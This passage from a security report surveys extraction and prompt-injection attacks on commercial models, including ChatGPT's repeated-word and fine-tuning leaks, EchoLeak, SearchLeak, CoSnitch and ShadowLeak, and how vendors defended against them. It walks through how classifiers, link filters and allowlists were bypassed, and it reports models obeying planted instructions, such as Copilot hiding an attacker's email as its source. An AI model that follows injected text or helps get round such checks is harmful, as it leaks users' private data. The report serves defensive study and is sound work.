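The same research team demonstrated one of these using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* that a small amount of fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 drop its conversational habits. In their most successful test, about 17% of the tokens it then produced belonged to memorised passages that were not in the fine-tuning data, 5.9 times the share from the repeated-word attack. GPT-4 reached about 11%. The team also kept some of the passages revealed by the repeated-word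 attack out of the fine-tuning data, then gave the fine-tuned model their openings. It continued more than 75% of them correctly for the next 50 tokens.

The second attack recovered text that the first had already exposed, which is good evidence that the two shared a cause. Nasr and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had blocked their repetition attack but that the general problem of divergence remained. They expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to stop without significant changes to the service.

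### When a quick filter is the right first step

OpenAI was still right to begin with a filter. The attack was cheap, it exposed real people's contact details, and anyone could copy it once the paper came out. Training a new model takes months, whereas OpenAI widened its server-side filter within five days of Dropbox's report. The filter also barely affected customers, since hardly anyone needs a chatbot to repeat a word thousands of times.

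A quick filter is harder to justify when the attack looks like ordinary use. Anthropic found this in June 2026, when its filter for a jailbreak also caught harmless coding requests. Either way, a company should keep the underlying flaw on its list of open problems after the filter goes live. If it closes the report because the reported prompt stops working, nobody has a reason to look for the next variant.

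The ChatGPT case suggests some questions to ask about any proposed fix:

- What does the fix examine, and what could an attacker change without losing the effect? The first filter examined runs of one token, and Dropbox got past it by using two.
- Which other routes lead to the same harm? A filter on prompts can't help if the attacker changes the model through fine-tuning.
- What would remove the cause, how long would that take, and what would it cost?
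- What test would show that the fix had failed? Sending the reported prompt again tells engineers almost nothing, so they need variants of the attack and, for memorisation, access to the model as it was before alignment.

### Removing the memorised text

The third question is the hardest for training-data extraction, because the cause lies in how models learn. Models are more likely to memorise passages that are repeated in training, and larger models memorise more. Nasr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on the same data repeatedly. Training a small model for longer can make it as good as a larger one that is more expensive to run, so part of the leak may have resulted from making the product cheaper.

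Removing duplicates from the training data did little to reduce memorisation in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers trained versions with and without this step. Nasr and colleagues estimated that it cut the number of memorised sequences by about 5% in a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) and left it practically unchanged in one with 6.9 billion. The share of output that was memorised text rose slightly in both. The researchers concluded that the removal had been too coarse. A tool that discards only documents that match as a whole, for instance, will keep a paragraph that appears in a thousand different pages. A finer search takes more computing and may remove text that a model ought to see often, such as standard software licences. It also helps only the next model, because the company has to train again.

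Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how far any one record can shift the model and adds random noise. In the simplest version, take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For any set S of possible resulting models, the training method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If S is the set of models that would recite a certain passage, including the passage in one record can multiply the probability of getting such a model by at most e^ε. But if the passage appears in k records, the limit becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7 for one copy and about 148 for five. The guarantee is therefore weakest for duplicated text, which is also the text that models are most likely to memorise.

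Google tried this on a realistic scale with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. It tested about a million sequences drawn evenly from the training data, most of which probably appeared there only once, and found no memorisation. The guarantee covers single records, so it protects repeated text less well. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested about 14,500 sequences that each appear at least five times in The Pile, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Comparable models without differential privacy completed about 11%, so the method reduced memorisation by roughly 30% on this text. Google does not publish VaultGemma's training data, and Diwan and colleagues made no comparison with text the model had never seen, so some of the 7.6% may have been predictable rather than memorised.

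The added noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches of data and more computing, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma*. Google's own comparison, reported in Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling*, put the model level with ordinary models from about five years earlier. A company could accept that for a specialised model trained on medical records, but it would struggle to sell a general assistant five years behind its competitors. The two remedies work better together, because removing duplicates lowers k in the formula above.

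A third option is to check the model's output against its training data before the user sees it. This leaves the memorised text in the model, but because the check looks for the leaked text itself, it should work against repeated words, fine-tuning and attacks nobody has invented yet, provided the company applies it everywhere it offers the model. The company already has the training data, so it needs only an index and the computing power to search it with every answer.

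It is hard to decide what counts as a match. A check for 50 identical tokens would miss a private telephone number, which is much shorter, and a passage with a few words changed. A stricter check would interrupt people who want to quote a public-domain poem or a standard contract clause. Google's Gemini models have a check of this kind, which returns an empty response when the output looks like copyrighted text. In 2025, researchers found that they could often avoid it by changing the settings and wording of their requests.

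### Whether the flaw remains

Those researchers were Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models, giving each model a short opening and then asking it to carry on. To avoid counting coincidences, they measured only long passages, of at least 100 almost identical words in the right order. As a control they included a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and all four failed to continue even its opening. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were the most striking:

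| Model | Jailbreak used | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because each comes from a single run and the team used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more when they started again at the beginning of each chapter. Its low score therefore reflects its safeguards more than how much it had memorised. Most of the other books yielded 10% or less. The team notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and found that the method still worked on some of the systems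 when the 90 days ended.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest passage reproduced by any of the models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

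The paper's best-known figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much less secure. It comes from pooling 100 attempts at every excerpt and counting each match of five or more words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that matches this short can easily arise by chance, or because the summary in the prompt supplied the words. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the original paper reported coverage of 20–51% even though no attempt reproduced more than 20 words in a row. GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* even after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, which was the paper's control. Cooper has an interest here as a co-author of the rival study of books and of both papers on ChatGPT, but anyone can check these objections against the published method.

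Liu and colleagues' own breakdown largely supports his view. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as covered came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% came from matches of 50 or more. But some cases were extreme. In GPT-4o, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a plot summary could plausibly explain.

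The dispute also affects how companies should test their fixes. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing a training passage does not by itself prove that a model memorised it, because models can sometimes produce predictable text that they never saw. It proposes running the same test on similar text from outside the training data and counting only results that clearly exceed that baseline. A company that skips this comparison could mistake a model's ability to predict ordinary text for a leak, or credit a fix with removing text that the model had never memorised.

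By either standard, the long passages show that commercial models from 2024 and 2025 still held memorised text and that alignment hid much of it. Liu and colleagues could observe this directly in Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published versions from before and after alignment. The unaligned version readily reproduced text from books, while the aligned version reproduced hardly any until fine-tuning brought most of the text back. Neither study tested the newer models that companies have since released.

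## Choosing where in the system to place the fix

A company that can't remove a flaw from its model can still stop the attack elsewhere in the product. For example, an attacker might try to steal mail by planting instructions in a message to an email assistant. The mailbox search has to pass that message to the model, and the stolen mail then has to leave through a tool or the display. Engineers can put a defence at any of these points.

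Microsoft (2025) sorts its defences against indirect prompt injection into two types: probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever text the model produces. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but uses both types, because nobody yet knows how to detect every injection.

### Where a defence can act

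The earliest point in the system for a fix is the input, where the application can limit what the model reads. If it leaves out mail from outside the company, an outsider can't plant instructions by email. This completely blocks that route, but the same text might still arrive in a document that a colleague downloaded and shared. It also makes an email assistant much less useful, since much of the mail that needs an answer comes from outside.

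A milder version lets the model read outside text but marks it. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it in a standard scheme that the model can decode. The system instructions then tell the model not to obey anything marked. The assistant can still read all its mail, but the defence works only if the model follows those instructions, so Microsoft calls it a probabilistic defence. The marking can also affect how well the model does its task.

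A classifier can check text before the model processes it. Microsoft trains its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. A classifier is easy to add to an existing product and stops attackers who reuse published wording. But it misses attacks that don't resemble its training examples, and it sometimes blocks harmless text. If a company receives a million emails a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, the classifier will block 1,000 legitimate emails a day.

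The next place for a fix is the model's own training. Providers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, including by showing it attacks that worked before (adversarial training). This helps protect every product built on the model, but it doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail, and a company that rents its model has to wait for the provider to do the training. Training can also make the model ignore instructions it should follow, such as when a user asks the assistant to send a colleague whatever her email requests.

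Engineers can also limit which tools and data the model can access. A model that can't open the payroll folder can't leak its contents, however thoroughly an attacker has misled it. Microsoft classes these detailed permissions as deterministic defences. They don't protect data the model is still allowed to read, and each restriction limits what the model can do for its user.

An output check examines the model's answer before the user sees it. It usually targets links and pictures, because their web addresses can carry stolen text to whoever runs the server. The user has to click a link for this to happen, but the browser requests a picture as soon as it displays the answer. An output check can remove these addresses if it recognises them in every form that the display accepts. However, it also removes links that the user wanted, and checking a complete answer before showing any of it makes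 the product feel slower.

If an address gets past that check, a control on outgoing requests can still block it. Web pages can carry a Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load pictures and other material. The browser enforces the list without involving the model, but the list doesn't cover requests that the provider's own servers make. Someone also has to maintain it, since a missing entry breaks a feature and an unnecessary one may let attackers send data out.

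The last defence is to ask the user. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft calls this very effective against theft and unwanted actions, though somewhat less convenient. It doesn't help when data leaves without the user being asked, as when a picture loads automatically. People who see many approval requests may also stop reading them. Some products now ask less often. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records that Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2026.

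### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test for choosing among these defences. He asks whether an agent combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could influence
- a way to send data out

An agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out unsupervised can be made to steal its user's data. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. An email assistant would be useless without private data, and without untrusted content it couldn't read mail from strangers. If it couldn't send anything out unsupervised, it could still find and summarise messages, which is most of what its users want. Removing unsupervised sending is therefore usually the fix that limits an agent least.

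Most companies have come to the same conclusion. Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM, and says the companies usually fixed them by closing the route the data took. Rehberger argues in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that closing that route is the only one of the three that anyone can realistically enforce for Microsoft 365 Copilot, because the product's purpose is to read private files and other people's messages.

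Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch, say, 95% of injections, which he calls a failing grade in web security. Attackers can keep trying, so this is a good argument against relying on a classifier alone, but classifiers can still help. Microsoft tries to block injections and also designs its products on the assumption that some will get through. It compares this approach to the protections in ordinary software that stop a programming error from becoming a usable attack.

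The test covers only data theft, so an agent that passes could still delete files or give its user false information on an attacker's instructions. It is also hard to be sure that an agent has no way to send data out. Microsoft points out that if an attacker can observe whether an agent used a certain tool, the agent can leak one bit of information by using it or not. The test applies to the whole combination of tools, so a user who connects a mail reader from one company to a web tool from another may create the trifecta without either company knowing.

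### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three capabilities in January 2025, when the security company Aim Security reported a way to steal data through it. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, calendars and chats, and at the time it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. An outsider couldn't use Copilot but could email an employee, who didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack began when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and its search retrieved the email along with internal documents.

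*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team got past Microsoft's safeguards one after another. The first was a classifier meant to keep prompt injections away from the model. The attack email was worded as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through. Ravia thinks this kind of wording is inherently difficult to detect, because colleagues routinely send each other instructions and good examples for training a classifier are scarce.

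Copilot then wrote an answer containing an outside web address with private data in it. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but the formatting language Copilot used has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognised only the common one. The attack still needed the user to click the link. The team then found the same gap in the filter for pictures, which load without a click.

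The browser still blocked images from the attacker's server because the page's Content Security Policy didn't list that server. The policy did allow many of Microsoft's own sites. The team first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that would do the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the stolen data to the attacker's server.

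Copilot also normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the victim afterwards. But the attacker's message included an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot followed it.

Each step suggests a defence that would have stopped the attack at that point:

| What the attack needed | What failed | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email retrieved alongside internal files | Nothing kept them apart | Leaving outside mail out of answers that draw on internal files |
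| Copilot following the email's instructions | The injection classifier | No known defence stops this reliably |
| An outside address in the answer | The link and picture filters | A filter that interprets the answer exactly as the display does |
| The browser contacting the attacker through another site | The Content Security Policy | Permitting no site that fetches addresses chosen by others |
| A victim who noticed nothing | Copilot's naming of its sources | Having the application list the retrieved documents, with no say for the model |

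The last of these would only have helped the victim discover the theft. The two defences on the output side look the most attractive, since neither removes anything employees use Copilot for.

EchoLeak also shows that extra layers can add little protection. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten should together miss only one in a thousand, provided they fail independently. In EchoLeak, the link and picture filters shared a gap, so they amounted to a single safeguard. The researchers also spent about three months studying the product, according to Fortune (2025), and could work on each obstacle separately until they had a method for it. Multiplying the miss rates therefore understates the risk from a patient attacker.

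Ravia calls the attack an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that a narrower name than "prompt injection" helps engineers design narrower defences. Willison (2025) sees nothing new in it because models have never been able to take account of where their text came from, and he is right about that cause. But Ravia's term describes something an application could check, namely whether an outside email is causing the model to use internal files. Aim had an interest in promoting the term, however, because it sells a product that looks for such violations.

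### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft issued a first fix in April 2025, but new problems turned up in May, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers that month. On 11 June it published an advisory for CVE-2025-32711, and Aim published its research the same day. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that the flaw had a CVSS score of 9.3 and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

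Microsoft said little about the fix itself. It told Fortune that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence. It also offered customers two optional controls, which SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes. One stops Copilot from processing external email, and the other stops it from processing email with a sensitivity label. These controls cut the first two parts of the trifecta but make Copilot less useful, which is presumably why Microsoft left the choice to customers.

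Reddy and Gujral (2025), two George Washington University researchers who had no part in the discovery or the fix, propose a more detailed set of remedies in *EchoLeak*: separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, filtering inputs and outputs more thoroughly, controlling access by where data came from, and tightening the Content Security Policy. They write that a hard separation in the prompt could have blocked the attack. But their example puts tags around outside text and instructs the model to treat it as lacking authority, so, like Spotlighting, it depends on the model complying. Access control by origin is the stronger proposal because the application could enforce it.

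They also say that Microsoft now strips embedded pictures and the less common form of link from incoming outside content. That change would be sensible, but Microsoft's public statements on EchoLeak don't confirm it.

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft said in an account of its defences that it looks for variants of each reported issue and protects against the whole class. For example, after Rehberger showed that Copilot could leak data through pictures, the company blocked that route deterministically and then took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

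### SearchLeak and the flaws before it

STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a later Copilot flaw, fixed by Microsoft in October 2025, that like EchoLeak was rated 9.3 and let outsiders obtain data without any action from the user. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26164* lists another in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a score of 7.5. The public records for both are too brief to show which safeguards failed.

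Rehberger published much more about a flaw he reported on 16 October 2025. Copilot had gained a feature that displayed a preview of web pages it had written. The preview removed ordinary pictures but had looser rules for fonts, which also load from a server. At first, the attack worked only if the user switched to the preview by hand, but Rehberger then found that an instruction in the injected text could make Copilot open it. In his demonstration, a user with a shared Word document open typed a greeting to Copilot, and the contents of an email went to Rehberger's server. Microsoft finished the fix on 5 March 2026.

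Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot that began when the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search request, which Copilot carried out as an instruction. Copilot found an email and put its subject line in the address of a picture. Subject lines can be sensitive because many services put login codes in them.

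Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answer into harmless plain text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so by then the browser had already requested a picture. The picture's address belonged to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the Content Security Policy permitted. The request used a Bing feature that searches for images similar to one at a given address, so Bing fetched the attacker's address, which contained the title of an email.

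Varonis, a data security company, says that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it. Microsoft could have made Copilot wait for the user to confirm the search, made the safeguard check each piece of the answer before it was displayed, or blocked the route through Bing that the policy allowed. Defences aimed at outside documents would have helped less. The attacker's words arrived in the place reserved for the user's own question, so spotlighting would have had no document to mark.

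Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for SearchLeak, says that the company has fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody exploited it, but doesn't explain how the fix works. It gives SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5, well below EchoLeak's 9.3. The gap may not reflect progress, because the US National Vulnerability Database, which publishes its own scores, gives both flaws 7.5, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* for EchoLeak and The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) for SearchLeak. Microsoft's severity guide for AI flaws reserves the "critical" rating for thefts that need no click. SearchLeak needs one click, and the advisory doesn't explain why Microsoft still rated it critical.

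### CoSnitch

Varonis disclosed another flaw, CoSnitch, on 18 August 2026, the day Microsoft released its fixes. It affected Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis had reported the flaw in December 2025, about six months before SearchLeak became public, so we can't use CoSnitch to judge whether Microsoft learned anything from SearchLeak.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) again starts with a link containing a request. In Copilot Personal, such a link normally fills in the question box and leaves the user to press Enter. An undocumented setting in the link skipped that step. The researchers found the setting by asking Copilot why a request couldn't run by itself and following up on each explanation. Copilot described the setting as disabled by Microsoft, but it worked when they tried it.

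The request told Copilot to search the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail, and then summarise a web page whose address contained what it had found. Copilot routinely fetches pages for users, so the theft looked like normal use. A list of permitted picture sites offered no protection, because the request for the page didn't come from a picture in the victim's browser. Varonis also found that hidden text in a web page could add instructions to Copilot's long-term memory, where they would affect every later conversation until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password.

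Microsoft gave CoSnitch the identifier CVE-2026-24301 and a score of 8.8. It reports no exploitation and credits three people, including a Microsoft employee, with finding the flaw. The fix isn't public. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. That change alone would have made the setting harder to find but left it working.

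### What recurred and what improved

EchoLeak and SearchLeak, which came a year later, are most clearly alike in how they got data out. Both used a permitted Microsoft site that would fetch any address it received. SearchLeak used Bing, which was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. This doesn't prove that the Bing route worked then, but a search for variants of EchoLeak could have started by checking which other sites on the list fetch addresses for anyone. Microsoft either didn't check or missed Bing when it did.

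Varonis had first used a link that carries a request in Reprompt, an earlier attack on Copilot Personal, and was surprised that the method also worked on the business product. Companies already use such links for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts were meant to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

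Microsoft's fixes didn't get faster. It took about four months to fix EchoLeak, four and a half to fix Rehberger's preview flaw and eight to fix CoSnitch. Three cases in two products don't establish a trend, but they show that even a server-side fix can take months.

Copilot's security did improve in some ways. SearchLeak needed the victim to click on a link, while EchoLeak needed only an email and an ordinary question. The newer safeguard on Copilot's answers dealt with web code in general, though it failed because of its timing. When Rehberger retried one of his attacks on the consumer product in 2026, Copilot consistently blocked the document he had used. He suspects that Microsoft had improved its input filters. Microsoft also fixed all of these flaws before the researchers who found them published the details, and neither Microsoft nor the researchers reported any exploitation.

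Rehberger thinks Microsoft shouldn't rely on a list of permitted sites. He found that the list varied with where Copilot was running, so Copilot in Word and Copilot in a browser could have different rules. Some lists included test systems, and some entries contained what looked like employees' usernames. Teams add to a list like this whenever they need a picture to load, and few people have a reason to shorten it. He would prefer that Microsoft adopt a method used by Google and OpenAI, which checks whether the exact address is already publicly known before the assistant opens it.

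## Stopping data from leaving through links and images

OpenAI took nearly three years to arrive at the method Rehberger recommends. He told the company in April 2023 that ChatGPT could send a user's conversation to a stranger by displaying an image, and OpenAI described its present defence in January 2026. In between, it tried several narrower fixes, but researchers kept finding ways around them.

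### How an address carries data

The first part of a web address names a site, and the browser uses it to find the right server. The browser then passes the rest of the address to that server, which uses it to determine what to send back. For example, when someone searches a shop's website for walking boots, the address of the results page usually contains the words "walking boots", which the server uses as the search terms.

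Servers commonly log the web addresses that people request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can steal data by getting a model to request an address on the attacker's site with a document title or an email address written into it. The attacker can then read the stolen text in the site's log.

Models write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, and the chat application converts it into a web page. The page contains each picture's address but not the picture itself, so the browser has to fetch the picture to display it. A picture can therefore leak data without a click, unlike a link.

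PromptArmor, a security company, warns that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a preview of a link when it arrives, so an agent that replies through one of them can leak data through a link nobody clicks. Agents that browse the web can leak data without an image or a preview, because they can open the address themselves.

### ChatGPT's first check

Rehberger emailed his report because OpenAI had no bug bounty at the time, and he found little interest there in fixing the problem, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Over the following months, OpenAI added plugins, web browsing and custom versions called GPTs to ChatGPT, and each new feature increased the risk. In December 2023, he could still collect a volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration. ChatGPT's web app began to check addresses the next day,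 as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*.

Before displaying a picture, the app now sent its address to an OpenAI server, which classified it as safe or unsafe, and the app left out any picture that failed. Anyone can read the sites permitted by a Content Security Policy in their browser, but OpenAI kept its rules on its server, so outsiders had to work them out by testing. Rehberger was puzzled that the check accepted some pictures on his own site and rejected others with almost identical addresses.

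Because the app had to ask the server each time, OpenAI needed to add the check to each app separately, and the iPhone app didn't have it. Rehberger suggested moving the whole check to the server, which would cover all the apps at once, and limiting the number of pictures in an answer. Willison called the check "half-baked" compared with blocking all outside pictures. Blocking them all would have been safer, and most users would have lost little more than some illustrations.

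Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* reports that by 2024 ChatGPT would load an image or open a page only if the address had already appeared in the conversation. This check would block an address that the model had just built from private data. But the conversation also includes the documents and web pages that the model has read, so an attacker can put addresses into it.

Rehberger reported further gaps in October 2024. The check trusted some large sites where anyone could open an account and see which requests arrived. In 2025, after a month of asking OpenAI for news, he reported in *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, that some of these gaps were still open. The possible harm had grown by then because ChatGPT had begun to include material from past conversations in its prompt, so one malicious PDF could expose old chats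 as well as the current one. He asked OpenAI to publish its list of trusted sites and to let business customers set their own. Around August 2025 OpenAI made changes that stopped the attacks he had demonstrated.

Tenable, another security company, reports in *HackedGPT* (2025) that the check also accepted a trusted site that forwards visitors elsewhere. A related Tenable report, *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), describes links that submitted a request to ChatGPT as soon as someone opened them. According to the report, OpenAI had rolled out a fix to everyone by 30 April 2025, but Tenable found six days later that the problem persisted. On 11 July OpenAI replied that it had improved the address check and restricted automatic submission.

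### When the agent opens the page itself

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025, reads sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to their mailbox and files. On 18 June 2025 the security company Radware reported that a planted email could make Deep Research send personal details from the mailbox to an outside server. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that OpenAI's check restricted the addresses of pictures ChatGPT displayed, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research opened.

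The request went out from OpenAI's own servers, so the user saw nothing. An employer's web filter couldn't have blocked it, because the request never crossed the employer's network.

The main remaining obstacle was the model's tendency to refuse suspicious instructions. Deep Research refused Radware's first attempts, but the company eventually reached a 100% success rate in its tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email clearly from the same attack and gives a success rate of 50%. Radware used several versions of the email, so both figures may be right.

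OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. It also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them. ChatGPT would refuse to add anything to an address, even when explicitly instructed to.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that this rule doesn't fully stop data from leaving. An address written before the theft can't contain the stolen data, but the rule still let ChatGPT choose which of the attacker's addresses to open, and that choice can convey information. Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, the platform that receives such reports for OpenAI, confirmed on 30 September that it could reproduce the attack, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. Radware announced it on 8 January 2026.

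According to the news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the new rule let ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the address appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it. The earlier rules had accepted addresses because they were already in the conversation, even though the attacker had written part of it. The new rule relied on a record that OpenAI compiled independently of the conversation.

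### Checking each address against a public record

OpenAI explained the full design on 28 January 2026. It runs a crawler, a program that follows public links across the web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data. When ChatGPT is about to open a page or load a picture by itself, the system looks for that exact address in the record. If it is there, ChatGPT can load it automatically. If not, the system either has ChatGPT try another site or warns the user.

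Suppose an assistant has read an email saying that a merger will close on Friday. An address containing that news is unlikely to have been on the public web beforehand, so the crawler probably won't have recorded it. The address of a newspaper article about the same company passes because the crawler found it on the public web. The crawler must work separately from users, because if the record included every address that ChatGPT had tried to open, one successful theft could make the next one look legitimate.

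The user sees the link's address and a warning that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. According to OpenAI's March post, this mechanism, called Safe Url, can either show the user the information that would be sent and ask for confirmation, or block the request. It also covers OpenAI's Atlas browser and the searches and page visits made by Deep Research, where ShadowLeak occurred. Small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs for a user are confined to a sandbox, an isolated area meant to detect unexpected communication and ask for the user's consent.

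OpenAI gives two reasons for rejecting a plain list of trusted sites. Many reputable sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a request can begin on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. People also visit far more sites than any list could hold, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them without reading.

Another reason, seen at other companies, is that a trusted site may store what it receives where an outsider can read it. Willison has collected several examples. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google site that also hosts forms, and in January 2026 researchers showed that an injection could use this to send out the contents of a user's mail. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files, could contact only listed sites by default, but one of them was Anthropic's own service, where an attacker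 can also have an account. Google's Antigravity allowed a site whose purpose is to record incoming requests. All of these sites are legitimate, so a reviewer who checked only whether a site was reputable would have approved them.

OpenAI claims only that its design prevents an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". The claim is limited to quiet leaks because a user can still approve a bad link. The design also doesn't guarantee that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions. OpenAI treats it as one layer of defence, alongside training, monitoring and regular attacks by its own testers.

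A small leak also remains within what the design covers, because a site's owner can see which of the site's public pages ChatGPT opened. Rehberger notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this. He suggests that OpenAI keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, or stop ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either measure would slow the leak but not stop it. He still calls the design a significant improvement.

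Rehberger's last worry is that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know about a good check or use it, which would leave their products unprotected. He had already seen this with the first check, which was missing from both the iPhone and Mac apps. PromptArmor found a similar omission in the pages where developers review the logs of applications they have built on OpenAI's models. Those pages displayed pictures unsafely, even when the developer had blocked pictures in the application itself.

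According to Willison, Microsoft had a comparable problem in May 2026. Its agent Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and the inbox displayed any external images in those messages.

The design will also inconvenience some honest users, because a crawler may never have seen a page published a minute ago, a private link to a shared document or a results page generated for one person. OpenAI's two posts give no figures for how often users see the warning or how many click through it. OpenAI objects to long lists of trusted sites because people stop reading warnings, and the same could happen here if the warnings are common.

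### Lockdown Mode

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting for people who handle sensitive material. It switches off most of the features that could make an outgoing request, rather than trying to judge whether each request is safe. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) gives executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of the intended users. The setting was at first available only to organisations, such as companies and schools, but OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

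With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. Search results may therefore be out of date or missing. ChatGPT may not display pictures in ordinary answers, and it can't download files for analysis. Deep Research and the agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself, don't work. Users can still upload files and generate images.

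According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not stop injections from reaching the model, so a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a user can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will stop all data from leaving, because connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques still pose some risk.

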